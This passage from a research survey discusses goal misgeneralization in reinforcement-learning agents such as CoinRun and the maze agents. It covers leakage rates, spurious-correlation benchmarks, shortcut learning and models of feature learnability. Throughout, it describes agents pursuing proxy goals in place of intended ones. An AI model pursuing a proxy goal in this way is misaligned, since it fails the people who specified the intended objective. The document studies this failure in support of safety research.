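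Maze I is the version of the corner maze that Langosco and colleagues built, with the cheese in the top right. When they enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, they were somewhat surprised that the agent kept heading for the corner, even though many training levels now had the cheese away from it. A likely explanation is that a slightly different proxy, "go to the top right and look for cheese there", still works well, because it wastes only a few steps and at γ = 0.999 that barely reduces the return. A leakage rate is therefore always relative to a particular proxy. The same training set can have many levels that distinguish the intended goal from "go to the corner cell" but hardly any that distinguish it from "go to the corner area", at least for a C large enough to matter.

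Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but only in the small share of training levels that distinguished the two goals. Domain randomization did badly whatever the region's size, even when it covered the whole maze. More varied cheese positions did not make up for how rare these levels were.

Training length also matters, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best return and so reduce ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for 200 million steps in most of their experiments. When they trained for longer in the cheese-on-a-dish maze with a leakage rate of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower rates, the agents still misgeneralized after 1.5 billion steps. These longer runs were averaged over only three training seeds, so the exact point of change is uncertain, but experimenters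 who report a leakage threshold should also report the training length.

Leakage can also occur within an episode. In Shah and colleagues' grid world with shields and monsters, the excess shield-collecting disappeared when agents trained on 100-step episodes. These agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes, because both had encountered situations without monsters. The layouts were the same, but the longer episodes lasted until collecting shields stopped being useful. Counting only the layouts that distinguish the two goals would have missed this.

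A leakage rate from one testbed can't safely be reused in another, because the threshold varied by a factor of ten even among three similar grid worlds. An experimenter who only wants to demonstrate goal misgeneralization should aim for α = 0. One who wants to test a remedy, such as training that seeks out high-regret levels, needs enough distinguishing levels for the remedy to use but few enough that ordinary training still fails. Finding that range requires training agents at several rates. This is practical in a grid world, where a run of domain randomization took Abdel Sadek and colleagues 40 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor. A CoinRun agent took about 30 hours on older hardware.

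### Checking the levels before training

An experimenter can look for unintended leakage before training anything, by writing one simple policy by hand for each goal and scoring both on many layouts. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used this check on a robot that can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's training reward comes from this count. Osei ran both scripts for 40 steps on each of 20 random layouts:

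| Scripted policy | Average final sensor score | Average deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Carries the dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The sensor scores are almost equal, but the deliveries, which are the true objective, differ widely. The reward itself is wrong here, since the sensor reading would credit hidden dirt in any situation, but the same technique can also be applied to CoinRun. One script would fetch the coin and another would run to the end of the level. The two scripts should earn the same reward in training levels, and the coin-fetching script should earn much more in test levels.

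Armstrong and colleagues' move-right script still collected more than half of the randomly placed coins, so a perfect coin-fetcher could beat it by less than half of the available reward. A test made of such levels therefore separates the two goals much less sharply than watching an agent run past a coin might suggest.

The number of layouts to check depends on how rare a leak the experimenter wants to find. Twenty were enough for Osei because the gap between the rewards was built into every layout. But if only 1% of levels are distinguishing, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. It takes about 300 levels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%. A script can check that many quickly. The experimenter should look at individual levels as well as averages, because a large difference in one level in a hundred barely changes the mean.

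In a small maze, one can classify every level exactly instead of sampling. For cheese in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis amounts to a short rule:

1. If the mouse can't reach the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing.
2. If the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing.
3. Otherwise the level is distinguishing.

The last step holds whether or not the mouse can reach the corner. If it can get there without touching the cheese, going to the corner and staying there is optimal for the proxy and earns nothing on the intended goal. If it can't reach the corner, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese. In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a quicker approximation and counted a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese was outside the corner.

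They calculated the best possible return exactly, using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to find the shortest distance between every pair of cells. If the cheese is d steps away, the best return is γᵈ⁻¹. In a level where the dish is separate from the cheese, the calculation treats the dish as a wall, because stepping on it ends the episode.

Keys and chests take more work, because the best policy has to choose an order. At most three chests can be opened in either kind of level. There are 6 ways to order the three scarce items, 720 ways to pick and order three of the ten plentiful ones, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. That makes 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all. To classify a level, the experimenter would also have to work out what the best key-gathering policies earn from chests and how far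 that is below the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead classified levels by the number of keys and chests. This is usually right, but it misclassifies a level in which all ten keys lie along the shortest route to the chests.

Solving each level exactly is worth the effort because layouts with the same elements can differ in what they show about the agent's goal, as Larian and colleagues' two grid worlds do. Knowing that a maze contains a mouse, a cheese and a corner is not enough to classify it.

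Scripts and exact solutions won't reveal a proxy the experimenter hasn't thought of, so it also helps to inspect the levels for accidental cues. In CoinRun, the coin always lies next to a wall during training, so "go to the wall" earns as much as "move right". Langosco and colleagues needed a separate test to tell these apart. Their keys-and-chests game displayed the agent's carried keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those pictures of keys instead of opening the remaining chests. The screen layout was part of the cause, but an observer might have attributed the behavior to a strong preference for keys or a failure to navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version records the carried keys in a separate grid of the observation, which makes them easier to tell from keys in the maze.

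The simplified mazes also have an accidental cue, because they are all the same size and the top left corner is always in the same place in the agent's input. "Go to the corner" and "go to this fixed position" therefore lead to the same place in every level, including the test levels. Telling the two goals apart would require mazes of different sizes.

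## What spurious-correlation benchmarks offer as a model

Researchers who study classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, also build training sets in which an accidental cue works about as well as the intended one. Images and sentences are simpler to work with than mazes because the experimenter can sort every example in advance by what it contains, set how often two features occur together, and score each combination separately.

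### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails when the test data differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images, since the network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which is lower for the smaller moons. The network classified by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

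The training images did not indicate that shape was the right feature, although most people would assume it was. The outcome also depended on the network, which was fully connected and so had separate weights for each position in the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

In this literature, the feature that defines the correct label is called the core feature, and the accidental cue the spurious feature. The core feature corresponds to the intended goal and the spurious feature to the proxy.

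### Four benchmarks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a classifier has to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit colored red or green. HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 152,064 generated pictures of dogs.

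| Benchmark | Core feature | Spurious feature | Correlation in training | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 95% of birds on the matching background | Each type half on land, half on water | Average and worst-group accuracy |
| Colored MNIST | Digit, 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green | Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another | Colour matches in 10% | Accuracy on the test set |
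| HANS | What the sentences mean | Words they share | Shared words give the right answer in 89% of relevant cases | Half follow the rule, half break it | Accuracy on each half |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Breed of dog | Background | 97% of each breed on its own background in one training set, 87% in another | Each breed on a new background, usually another breed's | Average accuracy |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Breed of dog | Background | Two breeds always on one pair of backgrounds, two on another pair | The pairs swap backgrounds | Average accuracy |

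### Average and worst-group accuracy

Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The table below gives the number of images in each group, as listed in *SAGE* (2026), and the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers. Classifier A uses only the background, while classifier B uses both the background and the bird.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
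| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96% |

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy. This estimates how well a classifier would do on more images like the training ones:

A: (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

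B: (0.99 × 3,498 + 0.80 × 184 + 0.60 × 56 + 0.96 × 1,057) / 4,795 = 97.2%

A classifier that ignores the birds scores 95%. If every test image counts equally instead, A scores 50.0% and B scores 87.0%. *HSFM* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group. On this measure, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, regardless of group size.

Classifier B resembles the original result. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training, which minimizes the average error, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group. Recent worst-group accuracies are much higher. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for Group DRO, which minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst, and 92.3% for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a balanced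 set of images. Both methods need someone to label at least some of the images by group.

The 60% also depended on how Sagawa and colleagues trained the network. Standard training reached 21.3% accuracy in the worst group with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. The penalized network could no longer memorize the rare images, and it got most of the worst group wrong even in training. The same training set can therefore produce a mild or severe shortcut, depending on the weight penalty and the length of training.

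Label errors can also distort these scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that Group DRO's worst-group score on Waterbirds rose after a change in the mix of species that made the test harder for most methods. This happened because of a known error in the dataset, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

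### When the training labels favour the shortcut

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time in both training and the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a version with two training sets of the same size, in which a classifier that looks only at colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. When digit and colour point to different labels in training, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate classifier there always follows colour.

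*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls it a structural failure when a classifier has to use a spurious feature to do as well as possible in training. In an underspecified problem, many classifiers do equally well in training, and at least one of them may rely on the right feature.

A goal misgeneralization experiment needs an underspecified problem. If CoinRun worked like Colored MNIST, an agent that pursued the coin would lose reward in training, and learning the proxy would be the correct response to a badly chosen reward.

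Colored MNIST still has two features worth copying. The first is that the link between digit and label is equally strong in both training sets, while the link between colour and label changes from 80% to 90%. A training method that is given the source set of each image can use this difference as evidence that colour is unreliable. The second is a control in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which swaps the roles so that colour is the core feature and the digit is spurious. The two versions have the same abstract structure, so any difference in the results must come from how the network processes digits and colours. An experimenter with a maze could do the same by training one set of agents with the cheese as the intended goal and another with the corner.

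The name "Colored MNIST" now covers several datasets, and scores from different versions are not comparable. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses the name for a standard benchmark and reports worst-group accuracy. The version in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) contains only the digits 0 and 1, and just one of its four groups is rare.

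### Errors that reveal a rule

McCoy and colleagues suspected that language classifiers relied on a simple rule, answering that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains every word of the second. The rule fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI, a standard training set of sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, and a classifier could learn a separate rule for such pairs.

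For each of three related rules, McCoy and colleagues generated 5,000 sentence pairs that follow the rule and 5,000 that break it. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure. Four models that did well on MNLI were almost always right on the pairs that follow the rules, but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that break them, where guessing would have given 50%.

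These results are from 2019 and are weak evidence about current language models, but the pattern is still useful to someone designing a test. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 50% on the pairs that break the rule, so a score close to 0% means it is consistently wrong. Scores also varied by sentence type, which the totals don't show. BERT, the strongest of the four models, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped but 39% on one type of sentence with "and".

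Spawrious has four labels, each a dog breed, so the experimenter can also see which wrong label a classifier chose. Waterbirds has only two, so a classifier that mislabels a landbird over water always gives the answer the background suggests, and a single mistake can't show whether it followed the background or was merely confused. In one Spawrious test, the dachshunds stood in snow, as most of the labradors had in the training images, and the classifier's most common error was to call the dachshunds labradors.

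Using standard training, Lynch and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers reached 71.3% accuracy on the hard one-to-one version and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many version. The same classifiers scored 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds. However, Lynch and colleagues had set the difficulty by searching through random combinations of breeds and backgrounds and using a standard classifier's errors as the guide. The scores therefore show how badly a shortcut can fail, but they don't measure how often networks learn one.

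### Partial and complete correlation

In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) show a bird on the wrong background, so the background and the label are only partially correlated. These images are the counterpart of distinguishing levels. They identify the intended label because only the bird predicts it in every image. If the experimenter removes them, the correlation is complete, and "label the bird" and "label the background" fit the training set equally well.

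Many remedies work only when the spurious correlation is partial. Group DRO, for example, gives extra weight to the rare groups, which it can't do if those groups are empty. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares training on all of Waterbirds with training on only the two common groups, and attributes such methods' failure in the second case to the lack of images from the rare groups.

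*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method for training data in which two features are completely correlated. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis learns both possible rules, one based on the animal and one on the background, and a person then chooses the right one.

1. It trains one network with two output layers, or heads, and both heads must label the training images correctly.
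2. It also shows the heads unlabelled images in which the features come apart, such as cows on sand, and trains them to give statistically independent answers.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets more of them right.

The quantity that training minimizes is

errors on labelled images + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance

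Mutual information measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabelled images reveal about the other's. The imbalance term penalizes a head for giving nearly all of those images the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two terms.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. If one head followed the background and the other always gave the opposite answer, they would disagree on every unlabelled image but use the same feature. Their mutual information would be high, because each answer could be predicted from the other. The Waterbirds validation set, which Lee and colleagues used without its labels, has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. A head that follows the bird and one that follows the background would agree on 600 of these 1,199 images, almost exactly half. Knowing one head's answer would barely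 help predict the other's, so their mutual information would be close to zero.

Lee and colleagues tested several methods on Waterbirds without the 240 images:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.0% |
| Two separately trained networks | 34.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

DivDis used 16 labels in this experiment, and on a simpler task a single label was enough to pick the right head. The labels supply the information that the training set lacks, much as one human choice did for Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent. The method needs unlabelled images that separate the features, and two heads are too few when four features all predict the label.

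Information about the right feature can also come from earlier training. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% under complete correlation, using a pre-training method that teaches the network to ignore backgrounds. If a network classifies images by the bird after training on completely correlated images, it may therefore have learned to do so during pre-training. The same is true of an agent that starts from a pre-trained network and pursues the intended goal.

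### Stress tests and training seeds

To find differences between models that do equally well on data like the training set, D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary test data would not reveal. They describe three kinds:

- A stratified test compares accuracy across subgroups, as worst-group accuracy does.
- A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training set in a chosen way, as in Spawrious.
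- A contrastive test changes one input and checks whether the answer changes as it should, for example by pasting the same bird onto the other background.

Contrastive tests give the clearest evidence about a single feature because they change only that feature. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water gives weaker evidence, because the two sets contain different photographs and one set may be harder to recognize. The equivalent contrastive test for an agent is to run it many times in one maze and move only the cheese.

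D'Amour and colleagues also trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the training seed. Models with similar ordinary test scores behaved differently on stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The researchers take this variation as a sign of underspecification, because a structural conflict should make every run fail in the same way.

Even if all the runs fail in the same way, the training data may have left the choice between rules open. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the images fitted both rules perfectly, but two separately trained networks did worse than guessing in their worst group. Networks with the same design can be strongly biased toward the same feature. So if every CoinRun agent runs past the coin, that doesn't show that the training levels favoured the end of the level over the coin.

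### What carries over to agents

The most useful idea to borrow from spurious-correlation benchmarks is crossing the features, so that the test includes combinations absent from training. Scoring each combination separately is just as important. For example, an average over all of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes with randomly placed cheese mixes levels that reveal the agent's goal with levels that can't.

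Scoring by group detects a model's reliance on a feature only if that feature was used to define the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* also changed the mix of images within the groups of Colored MNIST, and the worst-group accuracy of Deep Feature Reweighting fell substantially. A maze agent could likewise do well on average when the cheese is away from the corner but fail whenever the cheese is behind the starting point.

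Classifier research also shows how to vary the correlation between two features without changing how common either one is. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) builds training sets of 2,000 photographs from pairs of everyday objects. Each object appears in half of the photographs, but the chance of seeing the main object when the other is present ranges from 2.5% to 97.5% across the sets. A correlation is harder to isolate in a maze, because moving the cheese out of the corner usually also changes its distance from the mouse. An experimenter who varies the leakage rate should check that the average distance stays about the same.

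*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on some benchmarks do poorly on others, and that certain benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. This is a reason to test a remedy for goal misgeneralization in more than one environment.

The comparison fails when an agent's behaviour affects what it sees next and, in training, what it learns from, whereas a classifier sees the same images whatever it answers. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that there were usually plenty of trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and went through a long period of almost no reward before it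 learned to leave some standing. The agent's own progress, without any change to the environment by the experimenters, had led to a situation in which "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required different behaviour. The experimenters could not have listed that situation and its frequency in a fixed table of groups beforehand, because the frequency depended on the agent.

### Can a classifier have the wrong goal?

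Shah and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in image classification can count as goal misgeneralization, and reinterpret four published cases in this way:

| Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|
| Detect wolves rather than huskies | Detect snow |
| Detect malignant skin lesions | Detect rulers in the photograph |
| Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | Detect which hospital took the X-ray |
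| Detect criminals from their faces | Detect smiles |

They include the last case but don't endorse such research, which they warn can reinforce harmful stereotypes. In the first case, the researchers deliberately chose only wolf pictures with snow in them. The classifier then labeled any picture with snow "wolf" and any picture without snow "husky". It was bad at detecting wolves but close to perfect at detecting snow, which is why Shah and colleagues can attribute a goal to it.

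Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the problems are similar but think that in classification, failures of capability are hard to separate from failures of goal. They point to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers disagree about whether these exploit a defect in the classifier or a real pattern that people can't see. Langosco and colleagues find the distinction clearer in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to the reward.

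Deep Feature Reweighting offers some support for Shah and colleagues' view, at least for Waterbirds. Their definition of capability allows for a little extra training. Retraining only the last layer raises worst-group accuracy to about 92%, and that layer can only combine features the rest of the network already computes. So the network must have been able to pick out the birds even while its answers depended partly on the background.

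But a wrong label alone doesn't show this, because a classifier gives only one answer per image, and that answer has to be evidence of both its skill and its goal. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a classifier that scores 98–99% on familiar backgrounds must be able to tell those two apart by looking at the dog. When the backgrounds swap, a classifier that still relies on them chooses between the two wrong breeds, so its score no longer reflects that skill. A CoinRun agent shows both its skill and its goal in a single episode, because it has to jump chasms and dodge enemies on its way past the coin.

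## Choosing goals and proxies by how easily each is learned

When every training level rewards two goals equally, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns. Before training, an experimenter therefore needs at least a rough idea of learnability, meaning how readily a given network and training method learn one feature or goal compared with another. If a maze agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the network may have had trouble recognizing a small picture of cheese but none learning a fixed direction.

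### Why proxies might be easier

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect agents to learn proxies. First, a proxy may depend on features that are simpler than those of the intended goal, or that the network is biased toward for some other reason. For example, "move right" in CoinRun doesn't require the network to recognize a coin. Second, a proxy may be denser, so an agent pursuing it succeeds more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them caring more about things like food and love.

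The second reason is harder to apply to these experiments. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy reward. Those agents received the proxy reward directly, whereas a CoinRun agent receives nothing for moving right. Density can therefore make the proxy easier to learn only indirectly, for instance if the network's estimate of future reward rises as the character gets further along the level. The first reason has much more experimental support, though most of it comes from classifiers.

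### Which features classifiers prefer

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They built training sets in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. They froze each trained network and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from its internal activations, to find out which one the network represented. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture. The same order held in untrained networks, so testing an untrained network is a low-compute way to estimate which feature training will favour.

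A network may represent a feature without basing its answers on it. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined the networks' answers. In the training images, each label always went with one colour, one shape, one size and one orientation. The test images mixed these up. A small blue triangle, for example, might combine the size for label 1, the shape for label 2 and the colour for label 3, so the network's answer showed which feature it followed. Three kinds of network, each trained ten times from different starting weights, almost always followed colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks followed size.

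Scimeca and colleagues explain this by how complex each feature is. They looked for the smallest version of one network design that could learn to label the images by a single feature with less than 1% error in training:

| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The full-sized network of the same design preferred the features in the same order. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more settings of a network's weights follow a simple feature than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at a setting that follows the simple feature.

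### When the easier feature is less reliable

A network can prefer an easy feature over a hard one that predicts the label better. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits. Half the digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that depended on how digits combined. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy one even when the easy one matched only 80% of the time.

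In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it indicates the right label, and its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They made a feature more available by amplifying it in the input, and less available by passing it through random network layers that the classifier would have to undo. They measured bias by comparing each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear networks showed almost no bias.

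They also analysed a simplified two-layer network mathematically. By their measure, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a measure of how well it separates the two labels. A feature with a predictivity of 90% has a μ of about 1.28, and one with 80% has a μ of about 0.84. The less predictive feature therefore dominates once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times as large. The exact figure depends on several approximations, but the formula shows how availability can compensate for a lack of reliability.

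In an image test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the researchers varied the objects' sizes. A standard image network relied too heavily on the larger object, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. Someone building a maze can therefore adjust learnability simply by drawing one object larger. The result also helps explain how an imperfect proxy, such as collecting keys, can persist through training.

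### How one feature can crowd out another

*Gradient starvation* is one way the first feature a network learns can prevent it from learning a second. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to features that differ in strength.

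The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers. In a task with two labels, let m be the network's score in favour of the correct one. The strength with which an example pushes the network to raise that score is

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

This is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) but only 0.018 when m = 4. If colour alone brings every example to m = 4, training puts almost no further pressure on the network to use shape.

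Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. After a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, common forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not change this.

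Most of the game-playing agents described here were trained with PPO, which doesn't minimize cross-entropy, so the theorem in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't cover them. Their situation is similar, though. Once a CoinRun agent gets the full reward in nearly every level by running right, its actions rarely turn out better or worse than expected, so PPO gets little signal for changing the policy.

### Learnability depends on the network and the data

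Recent work suggests that a ranking of features by how easily they are learned would not carry over from one training setup to another. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two kinds of network to find a pattern hidden in a string of digits. Longer strings made the pattern harder to extract, and random label errors made it less predictive. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, handled label errors better, while simpler multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) handled long strings better.

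The amount of data mattered too. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network reliably learned patterns in strings of 16 digits. With ten times as many examples, the MLPs learned patterns in strings of 22 digits. The Transformers did worse with more data when the number of training steps stayed the same, and with unlimited new examples they failed on strings of more than 10 digits. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, so Paren's results don't isolate the effect of architecture, but they do show that the same feature can be easy or hard to learn depending on the setup.

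Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another as its training set grows. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

Here N is the number of training examples. A simple rule needs fewer total bits when N is small, but a more accurate rule can overtake it as N grows. Suppose that a rule based on shape takes 900 more bits to describe than one based on colour, but saves 0.3 bits per label. The shape rule needs fewer total bits after 900 / 0.3 = 3,000 examples. In tests with coloured digits, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the points where trained networks changed features.

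In a fully ambiguous training set, both rules predict the labels equally well. The saving per label is then zero, so the formula implies that no amount of additional data of this kind will cause a switch to a complex intended goal.

Ordinary training tends to favor simple features, but other methods can change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both halves predicted the label perfectly, but every network relied entirely on the digit. The 2026 paper reports a method that finds networks that use the photograph.

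### Preferences among coloured shapes

Brown and Young found feature preferences in maze agents trained with reinforcement learning. The 12 training objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with distractors brought the total to 298.

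For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. In each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Most of these pairs were unlike anything in training, so the agents might have chosen haphazardly. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The probability that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

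P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

An object with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Across all agents, the predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could have predicted the choices this accurately if the agents often preferred red to blue, blue to black and black to red. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, though training had not required this.

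The average scores show which features drove the choices:

- Shape usually outweighed colour, and the cross was the strongest feature of all. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects.
- There were exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
- Black was the weakest feature. It was also the colour of the maze walls.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
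- A feature that appeared in both stages grew stronger and held back new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The last result resembles gradient starvation. The agent could already find the red cross by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Averages over many agents support the general claim that shape outweighs colour, but any single agent's preferences could be due to chance in its training run.

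The classifiers in the earlier studies relied on colour more than shape, while most of these agents did the reverse, so an experimenter can't assume that the feature that was easier to learn in someone else's study will also be easier in their own.

### A model of how training creates preferences

Brown and Young also built a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, the same number as there are colours and shapes. Each feature also has a salience, which determines how quickly training changes its value. The following example uses a simplified version in which every feature has its own hidden variable.

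Suppose shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, and all the hidden variables start at zero. An agent then trains on a red cross.

1. Training raises each hidden variable in proportion to its feature's salience. The one for "cross" becomes 2k and the one for "red" becomes k, where k grows as training continues.
2. An object's value is the sum, over its features, of salience times hidden variable. The red cross is worth 2 × 2k + 1 × k = 5k.
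3. Training stops raising the values when the goal reaches a ceiling, V. At that point 5k = V, so k = V/5.
4. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it is worth 2 × 2k = 4V/5.
5. A red ring shares only the colour, so it is worth 1 × k = V/5.

A salience twice as large thus gives shape four times the value. Salience counts twice, first when training changes the hidden variable and again when the variable contributes to the object's value. In general, a feature's share of the goal's value is

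share = (its salience)² / (sum of the squared saliences of all the goal's features)

The model turns values into choices through their exponentials. If V is 5, the blue cross is worth 4 and the red ring is worth 1. Among episodes in which the agent reaches one of them, it picks the cross with probability

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%

The strength of a preference depends on the ceiling as much as on the saliences. When Brown and Young fitted the model to all their agents, they got a ceiling of about 1.43. With that ceiling and the same saliences of 2 and 1, the cross would win only about 70% of the time. A weak preference in a test could therefore mean that the two features were nearly equal in salience or that the agent placed a low value on the goal as a whole.

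The full model adds a starting value slightly below zero and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. The fitted strengths below play the same role as the squared saliences of 4 and 1 in the example:

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

These values fit the exception in the results, since red is stronger than diamond but weaker than the other three shapes.

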